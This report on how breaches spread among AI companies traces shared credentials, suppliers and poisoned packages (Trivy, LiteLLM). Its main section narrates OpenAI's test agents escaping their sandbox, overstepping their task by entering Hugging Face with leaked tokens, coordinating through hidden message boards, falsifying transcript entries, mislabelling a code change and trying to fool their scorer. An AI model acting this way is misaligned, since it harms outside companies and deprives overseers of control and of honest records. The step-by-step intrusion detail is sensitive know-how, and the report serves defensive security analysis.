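# How security breaches spread between AI companies, and how to limit them

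## How are AI companies' systems connected?

AI companies depend on outside suppliers for computing power, software, training data and security testing, and competitors often use the same suppliers. A breach at one company can sometimes give an intruder access to another company's systems or expose its data, which is called cross-company spread. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents (models that take actions on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where many organizations store and share models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that month that the agents were its own and that it had been testing them. How far a breach spreads depends largely on what the intruder can obtain at the first company and which other companies will accept it.

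### Credentials

A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, a key or a token. Programs need credentials as well as people. For example, a program that copies files to rented storage every night has to prove to the storage company whose files they are, and nobody is there to type a password or confirm a code on a phone. Its developers therefore give it a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. They store the key to that account somewhere the program can read it, so anyone else who can read that location can get the key too.

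Many of these credentials are bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for whoever holds them, like a train ticket with no name on it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way, without needing a separate secret key. The receiving computer checks the token and not who sent it, so a thief's request looks like the owner's unless something else, such as an odd location, reveals the theft. A scope (what the token permits) and an expiry time can limit the damage. The sample token in the standard lasts one hour. Companies also issue keys with broad permissions and no expiry date, which stay useful to a thief until somebody revokes (disables) them.

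Tokens also let one company's software act inside an account at another. Suppose a worker wants an AI assistant to read her calendar, which a different company hosts. Giving the assistant her password would let it do anything she can. Under the OAuth protocol, the assistant instead asks for permission, she approves, which creates an OAuth grant, and the calendar company's authorization server issues the assistant an access token. The assistant's maker never sees her password, which is safer, but it stores a token for every user who approved. An intruder at the assistant's maker can use those tokens to open calendars without breaching the calendar company.

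A common way for the calendar company to tell a genuine token from a fake is to check its digital signature. The issuer makes the signature with a secret, called the signing key, and other computers can check the signature but cannot produce it. A stolen token gives the thief one user's access, while a stolen signing key lets the thief make valid tokens for any user. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a case in which foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key. The key should have worked only in a vendor's commercial systems, but the vendor's enterprise and government systems failed to enforce that restriction and accepted the forged tokens. The attackers took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. In another case, reported in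 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an AI model in an OpenAI testing run found leftover signing-key material and used it to create a new administrator credential.

A computer can accept a signed token without contacting the issuer, which suits very large systems. The drawback, even when nobody steals the key, is that the issuer has limited means of cancelling a token before it expires, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out.

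These connections can let a breach spread because computers store credentials for other computers. Using access to one system to reach others is called lateral movement, and intruders often do it with credentials they find along the way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in the July intrusion the agents collected credentials from a processing machine and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked machines) over a weekend. The blast radius of a compromised system or credential is everything an intruder can reach from it. If a compromised machine holds a credential for another company's service, the blast radius extends into that company.

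### What an AI developer relies on

Some of the connections between AI companies' systems are public, because companies that sell to businesses publish lists of sub-processors, the outside firms that handle customers' data for them. OpenAI (2026) listed 19 as of July 9, and Anthropic listed 20 that month, according to a copy archived by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies. Six firms appear on both lists: Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out cloud computing; Cloudflare, which routes web traffic; Intercom, which provides customer support; and WorkOS, which handles sign-on for business customers. WorkOS is an identity service, as is Okta, which OpenAI uses to authenticate users. Other companies' systems rely on identity services to confirm who people are, so a breach at one could matter more than its size suggests.

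An overlap between the supplier lists is weak evidence by itself of how a breach would spread. OpenAI uses WorkOS only for customers who choose it, and its support suppliers receive only what a customer shares in a support case. The lists cover customer data, so they leave out most of what goes into making a model. Neither includes a model hub such as Hugging Face, a registry of software packages, or the firms that test models for dangerous abilities.

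The most visible connection between rival AI companies is that they rent computing power from the same providers. CoreWeave rents out GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. When it signed Anthropic in April 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that nine of the ten leading AI model providers now used its platform. That is the company's own count, but OpenAI is certainly among them, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. Cloud companies usually run several customers' work on the same infrastructure and rely on tenant isolation to keep those customers separate. SiliconANGLE describes the alternative as a cluster that serves a single organization, but even there the provider's staff and management software may still have access.

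Some developers rent computing capacity from direct competitors. Anthropic has two agreements with SpaceX, which has its own AI business, that would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic also has longer-term commitments with Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

AI developers build their software on open-source packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that outsiders write and give away. Programmers download them from package registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and installing one package commonly installs others that the programmer never chose. Model hubs work roughly like package registries, but for models and datasets.

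An AI gateway is software that passes requests to several AI providers and usually holds a key for each. Cloudflare (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms behind its gateway, and CoreWeave behind a separate AI service. Cloudflare also carries traffic for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two developers answer requests from Cloudflare's customers. Microsoft is in a similar position. It rents computers to both developers, and *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that since June 2026 some requests to its Copilot assistant can go to machines that OpenAI operates, much like the arrangement Microsoft already had with Anthropic. Knowing which company pays the other therefore doesn't reliably show which way a breach might spread.

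Developers also use the same contractors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have paid startups such as Scale AI billions of dollars to hire workers who teach models to write better prose and code, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Meta then agreed to pay close to $15 billion for 49% of Scale, a supplier to its rivals. Mercor, a younger data contractor, has worked for the same four companies, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Irregular, which tests what AI models can do in realistic cyberattacks, says all four have used it too. It therefore handles several developers' models, sometimes before release.

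### Four routes from one company to another

The simplest way for an attacker to move from one company's systems to another's is to use a stolen credential. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reported that during the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents found publicly exposed credentials and used them to get into four accounts at four other services. This kind of intrusion requires no flaw in the service's software, because the service lets in whoever holds a valid credential.

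In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches victims through software or services they trust. For example, an attacker who gains the ability to publish under a known package's name can release a malicious version. Companies then install it, and the code runs with whatever permissions the installing machine has. In May 2026, such an attack through TanStack, a common open-source library, hit two OpenAI employees' devices, and a limited set of credentials was stolen from source-code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had misused the credentials. It also observed that attackers increasingly target shared dependencies and development tools instead of any single company, which makes sense because one malicious package can give them access to many companies.

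An intruder can steal a company's data without entering its systems if another company holds that data. The Next Web reported that a breach at Mercor may have exposed its clients' training strategies and how they select and label training data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Replacing stolen keys, the usual remedy after a breach, would not make exposed training methods secret again.

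The remaining route is a weakness in a shared platform, where the provider's software or settings fail to keep systems apart. A mild example involves the testing firm Irregular, which ran tests of OpenAI models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. A configuration error left the environment connected, and in one test a model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of the fictional target. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the episode. The website did not belong to another of Irregular's clients, so the episode is evidence that a testing firm's mistake can affect outsiders, but weaker evidence about leaks between the developers that use the same firm.

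Real incidents combine these routes. Intruders got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway package that attackers had poisoned using a stolen credential. The intruders may have taken data, some of it belonging to other companies.

Incidents also differ in how they spread. In a chain, an intruder at company A finds something that gives access to company B, and something at B gives access to company C. The attack can fail at any step. B can protect C by revoking one key in time, even if nobody at B knows that C was the goal. In simultaneous exposure, one provider's failure exposes all its customers at once, so the intruder doesn't need to move from one customer to another. A customer's own defenses may then matter much less than how much the provider holds and how it divides what it holds.

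The TanStack attack reached OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI developer, through the same library at about the same time. It then spread into Mistral's own software. Mistral (2026) traced the trouble to a developer's device and an automated worm, a program that spreads itself, which led to the publication of infected versions of Mistral's packages. One of these harvested credentials from Linux machines that ran it. Mistral customers who installed that version could therefore be exposed through a library they may never have used.

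### What one stolen credential can reach

Much depends on the provider's design, as a hypothetical example shows. A gateway company passes requests to three AI providers on behalf of 100 customers. Each customer has an account at each provider and has given the gateway one key to each account, so the gateway holds 100 × 3 = 300 keys. It keeps them all in one store that its administrators can read.

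If an intruder steals one administrator credential from a gateway that holds keys for 100 customers at three providers, the intruder can copy all 300 keys and act as any customer at any provider. This can happen without a mistake by any customer or provider, and the providers see only valid keys. Someone must then revoke all 300 keys. Because each key belongs to a customer's account, the gateway may have to contact all 100 customers and wait for them to act.

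If the gateway keeps each customer's three keys in a separate compartment, with a different credential for each and no master credential, the same theft yields three keys instead of 300 and exposes one customer instead of 100. That customer still loses control of its accounts at all three providers. If the gateway divided its store by provider instead, the intruder would get 100 keys and reach every customer, but at only one provider.

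| How the gateway stores the keys | Keys within reach | Customers exposed | Providers involved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One store for everything | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| One compartment per provider | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| One compartment per customer | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| One compartment per customer, but the thief has a master credential | 300 | 100 | 3 |

These numbers count the ways an attacker could get in, but not what each one gives access to. A thief can use any key that sends questions to a model to run up the customer's bill, and can also take the customer's data if the key can read stored files.

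The master credential in the last row is the hard part in practice, because somebody has to be able to repair the system and it is convenient to give that person access to everything. Dividing the store into compartments also doesn't fully protect the keys, since the gateway's software must use a customer's key whenever it forwards that customer's request. An intruder inside that software could collect the keys one by one as requests came through, without opening any compartment.

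## How did OpenAI's test agents get into Hugging Face?

The agents got in by uploading datasets through ordinary users' accounts, using tokens exposed in a public dataset. Hugging Face's machines opened the uploads automatically, and flaws in that process caused them to return credentials for its production systems, which serve its users. Before that, the agents had to leave OpenAI's network and find an outside computer to work from. In all, they used systems belonging to OpenAI, a customer of the cloud company Modal, a user of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and Hugging Face.

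Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and OpenAI followed with a technical report on August 26. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and had switched off its usual cybersecurity filters. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

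Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first at 02:28 on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). (All times here are UTC.) noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them on July 11, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

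| Date | Whose system | What opened it |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 to July 9 | OpenAI's package service | A credential that many test workloads shared, and later other flaws in the service |
| July 9 | A customer's application on Modal | No credential needed |
| July 9 | A user's account at Organization 1 | A leaked credential |
| July 10 | Users' accounts at Hugging Face | Exposed user tokens |
| July 11 | Hugging Face's dataset workers | Flaws in how they opened uploaded datasets |
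| July 11 to 12 | Hugging Face's clusters | Credentials taken from the workers |
| July 12 to 13 | Hugging Face's private network and source code | Keys stored in the clusters |

### One credential for many agents

Agents that write and run code need software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service from JFrog, to fetch packages for its test agents so that they wouldn't download them directly from the internet. Every agent could reach this service, which had internet access. OpenAI gave many of the test workloads the same credential for the service.

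The shared credential caused trouble well before July. It let agents store files as well as fetch packages, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave notes for each other without exploiting a software flaw. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task posted a request for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board.

On June 26, agents found a flaw that let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. Giving each workload its own credential probably would not have prevented this, since the flaw seems to have worked with any valid credential. But revoking a shared credential cuts off every agent using it, and separate credentials would have made it easier to identify the responsible agent and revoke only its access.

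The agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out on July 4, which led OpenAI to discover the takeover. The company set up a clean copy, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Within two days, agents had reached the public internet by exploiting other, previously unknown flaws in the same service. They had also started a new message board, this time writing messages as folder names. According to Wijk and colleagues, this took only the permissions that an agent needs to install packages, so a more restricted credential would not have helped much, but a separate package service for each test would have.

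For other companies, the most important control was the one on the package service's outbound connections. OpenAI had restricted what the agents could contact, but the package service they were allowed to use gave them a path to the internet, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A store filled with approved packages in advance, with no outside connection, would have closed this path, but it would have been less convenient because somebody has to add each missing package before an agent can use it.

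OpenAI's report describes several flaws in the package service that agents exploited between May and July, though early accounts mention only a single zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker). Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that JFrog's release notes for the corrected version list eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The agents may not have used all eight, because OpenAI also had its own models search its infrastructure for weaknesses after the incident. OpenAI stresses that it was running the software itself and that the incident did not involve JFrog's cloud service. Other companies that ran the same version themselves presumably had the same flaws until they updated.

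### An open application on Modal

The agents had internet access but still lacked a convenient computer to work from. Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as coming from bots on an OpenAI server, and the package service could relay only limited kinds of request. They found a suitable computer on Modal, which rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers was running an application for CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and the application would run code for anyone who sent it.

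Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published an endpoint (an address that accepts requests from other programs) without authentication (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents used it to take full control of the customer's container, the isolated space where the application ran. From then on, they could run programs, send requests to other companies and collect the results outside OpenAI's network controls. Hugging Face's investigators found that the container was the base for the whole campaign.

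Requiring a credential at the endpoint would have been the obvious defense. OpenAI's timeline also records agents sharing a CyberGym API key along with instructions for exploiting the application, which is slightly puzzling because both OpenAI and Modal describe the endpoint as open to anyone. Limiting which outside systems the application could contact would have been a useful second defense, since a program that grades benchmark solutions has little reason to contact a model hub's internal services.

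Modal says that nobody compromised its platform or the isolation between its customers. It has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI also reports that the agents stayed inside the customer's container. Hugging Face, which recovered some of the agents' logs from that container, likewise describes a customer's misused application rather than a breach of Modal. This isolation therefore seems to have protected Modal's other customers, but it did not protect Hugging Face, which the agents attacked over the internet.

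The two companies' accounts give different times for this stage. Dubach, working from Hugging Face's account, puts the first recovered command run with full control of the outside container at 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI's account puts the first confirmed code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. Hugging Face's earlier time may reflect better evidence, because Hugging Face had logs from that machine. Either way, the agents controlled a container outside OpenAI two days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

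### A leaked account at Organization 1

Organization 1, which OpenAI has not named, runs a platform where developers store software. On July 9 at 18:14, agents found a credential for a user's account on the platform in an archive of a public text-sharing site. Forty-five minutes later they were storing material in the account. Over the next four days they used it to store responses from other services, stolen credentials, and files for later attacks.

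The account's owner or Organization 1 could have stopped this by revoking the credential after it leaked. An expiry date might also have stopped it, even if nobody noticed the leak. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected Organization 1's systems or data beyond this one account.

The account also helped the agents attack OpenAI. On July 13 they placed a malicious package in it and took control of OpenAI's package service by having the service fetch it. They then stole the key used to sign the service's administrator tokens and forged a valid token. Separately, they got the service to store one of their files under the name of a trusted file, so that test machines that requested the trusted file might run theirs instead. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did. The package service would have been much harder to attack in this way if it had accepted files only from approved sources.

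The agents also got into accounts at other services, but OpenAI's August report gives details only for Organization 1 and the application on Modal, so it is hard to judge how much those other accounts contributed.

### Fourteen Hugging Face tokens

At about 09:40 on July 10, an agent found Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens and reports that the accounts had write permission, so anyone holding a token could upload files. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working credentials, possibly because they counted only what the agent posted at first or because the analysis software they relied on missed some. The difference matters little for what followed, since the agent needed only one working token to upload a dataset.

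These were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so the agents could use them. None gave access to the company's internal systems, but they let the agents send files to Hugging Face, which would process them.

Hugging Face could have blocked this step by scanning public datasets for its own tokens and revoking any it found. The users could also have limited what their tokens permitted. But these measures might not have stopped other attackers. The agents had tried to register their own accounts, and OpenAI has seen no case in which they succeeded. A human attacker could probably have signed up normally and uploaded the same files.

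### The machines that opened the datasets

Hugging Face shows visitors previews of many of the datasets that users upload. Machines called dataset workers produce these previews, which requires opening files from strangers. At 04:35 on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a weakness in how the workers read one file format. Three minutes later, a worker returned some of its configuration, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. By 05:04, the credentials were on the agents' message board.

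Other agents could now use these credentials without repeating the attack. One used a shared credential to get another worker's configuration and, from that, the keys to some cloud storage, then reported on the board that the keys worked. A GPT-5.6 agent took a credential from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of agents dropped other projects to work on the attack after one of them reproduced the original method.

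So far the agents could read files on the workers but not run programs there. At 16:07 the same day, an agent ran a command by exploiting a second weakness, in how the workers handled a dataset's settings. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. They sent many of their instructions through a public dataset on Hugging Face and collected results there. Blocking the workers from contacting outside systems would probably not have stopped this communication, because the workers were exchanging data with Hugging Face's own service.

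A better control would have been to keep credentials away from the process that opened the files. Hugging Face acknowledged in its first disclosure, on July 16, that data processing is where AI platforms are especially exposed. A platform that previews strangers' files has to expect that a file will eventually exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. If the process that reads the file has no credentials and cannot read the worker's configuration, the attacker gains very little.

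Limited permissions worked as intended in one place. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for the machine running a worker. The credentials let it read information about that machine and the worker, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets. Other agents got past such limits by a different route.

### From one worker to several clusters

An agent on a compromised worker got into a more privileged program on the same machine, then took full control of the machine. Shortly before midnight on July 11, an agent used a worker's service-account token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, it could list about 54 destinations and had administrator-level, read-only access to one cluster. Early on July 12, agents created new workloads in two connected clusters. One workload could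 read and write the whole disk of the machine it ran on.

OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and machine-level access in multiple clusters. Their access varied by cluster. In one they could view everything, and in another they could take over a machine. An intruder with either kind of access can usually find more credentials.

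The access tool's secret was similar to the master credential in the earlier gateway example, and a program on a machine that handled strangers' files could read it. Denying the worker's account permission to read the secret would have removed this route. Separate credentials for each cluster would have limited the damage if another program leaked one.

Over the next day, the agents collected credentials for systems far beyond the clusters. OpenAI lists credentials for production databases, several cloud providers, the company's internal messaging platform and its code repositories, as well as dozens of keys for other companies' services. The agents also obtained signing material, which they used to forge a token and download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. The user could not have prevented this by protecting a password or replacing a token, because the agents needed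 neither.

### The private network and the source code

Hugging Face kept its source code behind a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only enrolled machines. At 20:18 on July 11, the agents found a key for enrolling machines among the secrets stored in a cluster. At 22:59 the next day, they used it to enroll the container on Modal, so the restrictions on the code repositories no longer distinguished it from the company's own machines.

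Almost 27 hours passed between the theft of that key and the enrollment. Revoking the key in that time would have prevented the enrollment, but the company would have had to notice the theft first. Requiring a person to approve each new machine could have prevented it even if the theft went unnoticed.

By 00:50 on July 13, the agents had downloaded four private repositories. They also changed code in a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. The request set off Hugging Face's automated checks, which ran a small program that contacted the agents. Nobody merged or released the change. Wijk and colleagues note that the agent had given it an innocuous and inaccurate description.

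At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. They suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but don't know what it was. The remaining agents still joined the private network and took the source code. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

### What the agents did not reach

Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. It found no effect on other public models, datasets, hosted applications or packages. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries on the dataset service. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked.

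The evidence is strongest that the agents did not tamper with the software Hugging Face publishes. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean, and a company can compare such files with known good copies. OpenAI's account, which draws on different records, also describes a code change that had no effect. The absence of tampering was the most important limit on the spread, since an altered package or model could have started a supply-chain attack on the companies that download from Hugging Face.

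It is harder to be sure what the agents read, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and investigators have to rely on logs. Hugging Face had its own platform logs and those it recovered from the container on Modal, but it says the 17,600 actions are the ones it was able to recover, and it deciphered only most of the agents' encrypted material. The agents also held credentials for production databases. OpenAI mentions that agents copied private rows and archives, but doesn't say how many datasets these came from. I would treat "five datasets" as what the investigators could find, which may well be everything the agents read.

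No outside group has publicly checked the figure. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of the incident. The METR and Redwood study did not cover the extent of the break-in, but it raises a question about whether the records are reliable, because Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI says that, as far as it observed, the agents' attempts to falsify their recorded actions did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see, though it may be referring to different logs. The falsifications in the transcripts were small, obvious tests. The researchers looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

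The dozens of keys for other companies' services are the largest unresolved risk of the breach spreading between companies, although OpenAI does not name any company that the agents used them to enter.

### Why the agents wanted in

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

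Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions, and OpenAI largely agrees. Wijk and colleagues partly disagree. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find records showing how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

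This version fits the agents' messages better, since an agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it. But the researchers had six days to study an enormous amount of text, and they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The hundreds of agents may also have had more than one motive. OpenAI had not set up the scorer they feared, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

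### The tokens used in May

OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face tokens before. On May 13, an agent in a training run was looking for a missing file and searched Hugging Face as a possible source, using a token it had found exposed on the internet. On May 26, agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and then a small application on Hugging Face that relayed their requests to other websites. OpenAI had given the agents some internet access in these cases, so they did not have to break out to reach Hugging Face.

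*AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) presents the May 26 activity as the start of the July attack, with agents probing Hugging Face for two months. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the two, and that the May activity took place in an unrelated research workload. No outside researcher has tested OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the official starting date, but nearly all of their material is from July 7 or later.

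OpenAI is probably right that this was not one continuous operation. The May agents were working on different tasks, and there is no published evidence that they stole anything the July agents later used. But the behavior seems to have carried over, which is possible without a plan because a model can learn a habit in May and repeat it in July. OpenAI writes that the research model behind most of the July attack was in training while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access existed. It also found that improvised communication between agents sometimes earned rewards in training, which made the model more likely to try it again.

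The practical lesson for Hugging Face is much the same under either version of events. Exposed tokens had already let OpenAI's agents act in Hugging Face users' accounts two months earlier, and 14 more were available in July.

### Security and alignment

OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of both security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. OpenAI also concedes in its technical report that its security controls needed strengthening.

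In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) offers a simpler explanation: OpenAI made the familiar mistake of running hostile code in separate compartments and then connecting them all to one service with network access. Web browser designers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually escape a sandbox, so they add further barriers. Horatau argues that OpenAI should have done the same for a model it had trained to find and exploit flaws.

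The record supports much of this. An isolated package service would have kept the agents inside OpenAI regardless of what they were trying to do. Any competent attacker could also have carried out several of the later steps, since exploiting a leaked password or an application without authentication doesn't require advanced AI. Even if the agents had behaved better, Hugging Face's dataset workers would still have exposed credentials to the next person who uploaded the right file. Security controls can limit spread between companies whether the attacker is a person or any company's model.

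But Horatau's account leaves out how the agents behaved. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. After OpenAI repaired the package service, they kept going and found new flaws in it within days, so a control that would stop one intruder may not last long against hundreds of agents that share every discovery.

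Some evidence suggests that alignment measures could have helped. After the incident, OpenAI ran experiments, which it calls preliminary, on how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. Even if that result holds, tens of thousands of agents could still make some attempts.

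OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" is less convincing. OpenAI attributes the behavior to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long running times and messages from other agents. But its own review found that probing of systems outside the task increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that successful probing sometimes earned a reward. Impossible tasks also set off the agents' searches in May.

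## How does one compromised software package reach many AI companies?

Companies' build systems often install new versions of packages automatically, and the machines that do this often hold credentials for other services. A malicious version can therefore collect credentials from many companies within hours. Attackers can then use the credentials to poison another package or enter a company's systems. Both seem to have happened in spring 2026. Attackers used a compromised security scanner, Trivy, to poison the AI gateway package LiteLLM, and the poisoned LiteLLM led to the breach of Mercor, a data contractor whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The companies involved have confirmed most of the chain as far as Mercor, but what the attackers learned about Mercor's customers is much less certain.

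### The scanner: Trivy

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Developers often run it in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests their code and packages it for release. The pipeline needs credentials to publish the software, and a program running inside it can sometimes read them.

In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's pipeline and stole a privileged access token, according to the timeline in Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) adds that the team did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time. For a few days, a thief with one working token could have used it to copy the new credentials.

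On March 19 the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed what existing version labels pointed to, including 76 of the 77 labels for a component that runs Trivy on GitHub, a platform where developers store and build code. A project that had deliberately stayed on an older version could therefore receive the attackers' code under the old version's name. The malware collected credentials before running the real scan, so developers saw the results they expected.

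Aqua contained this attack in about three hours, but on March 22 it found that the attackers had regained access and published more malicious versions. Some of these went out through Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded Trivy there up to 01:36 UTC on March 23.

Aqua has confirmed the stolen token, the incomplete rotation and the malicious releases. It is less sure who was responsible. The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a hacking group, and resembled the group's earlier tools, but Aqua points out that the name could be a false flag.

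### The gateway: LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 AI models through one interface. Companies can run it as a gateway or build it into their own software. The company that develops it, also called LiteLLM, scanned its code with Trivy but had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so its pipeline could use a malicious one. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame two further weaknesses: every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it did not need them.

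On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to the package registry PyPI. A second followed 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). Both versions searched the machine for passwords, keys and tokens and sent any they found to the attackers. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub remained clean, so a developer who read it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

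LiteLLM has confirmed the malicious versions and what they were designed to steal. It describes the link to Trivy as its current understanding, so that link is an inference. The inference is strong because PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause without qualification, and the malicious Trivy was built to collect the kind of credential used to publish LiteLLM. Aqua had published guidance for Trivy's users on March 20, so LiteLLM may have had four days in which replacing its publishing credentials would have prevented the malicious release.

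Reports disagree about when the LiteLLM attack happened and how long the malicious versions stayed on PyPI. The Next Web dates the attack to March 27, when a similar compromise of another Python package, Telnyx, came to light, but LiteLLM's own account clearly dates it to March 24. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which removed them, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes, and an NHS Digital alert (2026) implies almost three hours.

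PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better than LiteLLM's does. According to Integrity360, researchers discovered the malware at 11:48, when 40 minutes had already passed. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads. If those had all happened within 40 minutes, the rate would have been nearly 3,000 a minute, but PyPI puts the rate for all LiteLLM installs at about 1,700 a minute. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check which version they got.

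### Why a few hours were enough

PyPI calculated from download counts that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installs fetch the newest version. Probably few of these involve a person deciding to upgrade. Suppose a company's pipeline rebuilds its application and reinstalls the packages whenever a programmer changes the code. If nobody has pinned LiteLLM to a specific version, the first rebuild after a malicious release installs that release, which may steal the company's credentials before anyone there has heard of the problem.

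Some affected companies may never have chosen LiteLLM, because other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, install it for their own use. The second malicious version also ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM.

Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) attributes the discovery to a bug that made the malware start endless copies of itself and crash the machine. Trend Micro sells security products and has a reason to sound alarmed, but it is probably right that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed for longer. Even with the crashes, the first report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Removing the package stopped new installs, but the attackers could still use the credentials they already had.

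The number of downloads doesn't show how many organizations lost credentials, since one pipeline can install a package many times a day. In August, the security firm CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 pipelines, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data … leaked online* (2026). A second firm, Hudson Rock, supported the finding using stolen files it had obtained. The organizations include Cisco, Samsung and Amazon's cloud business.

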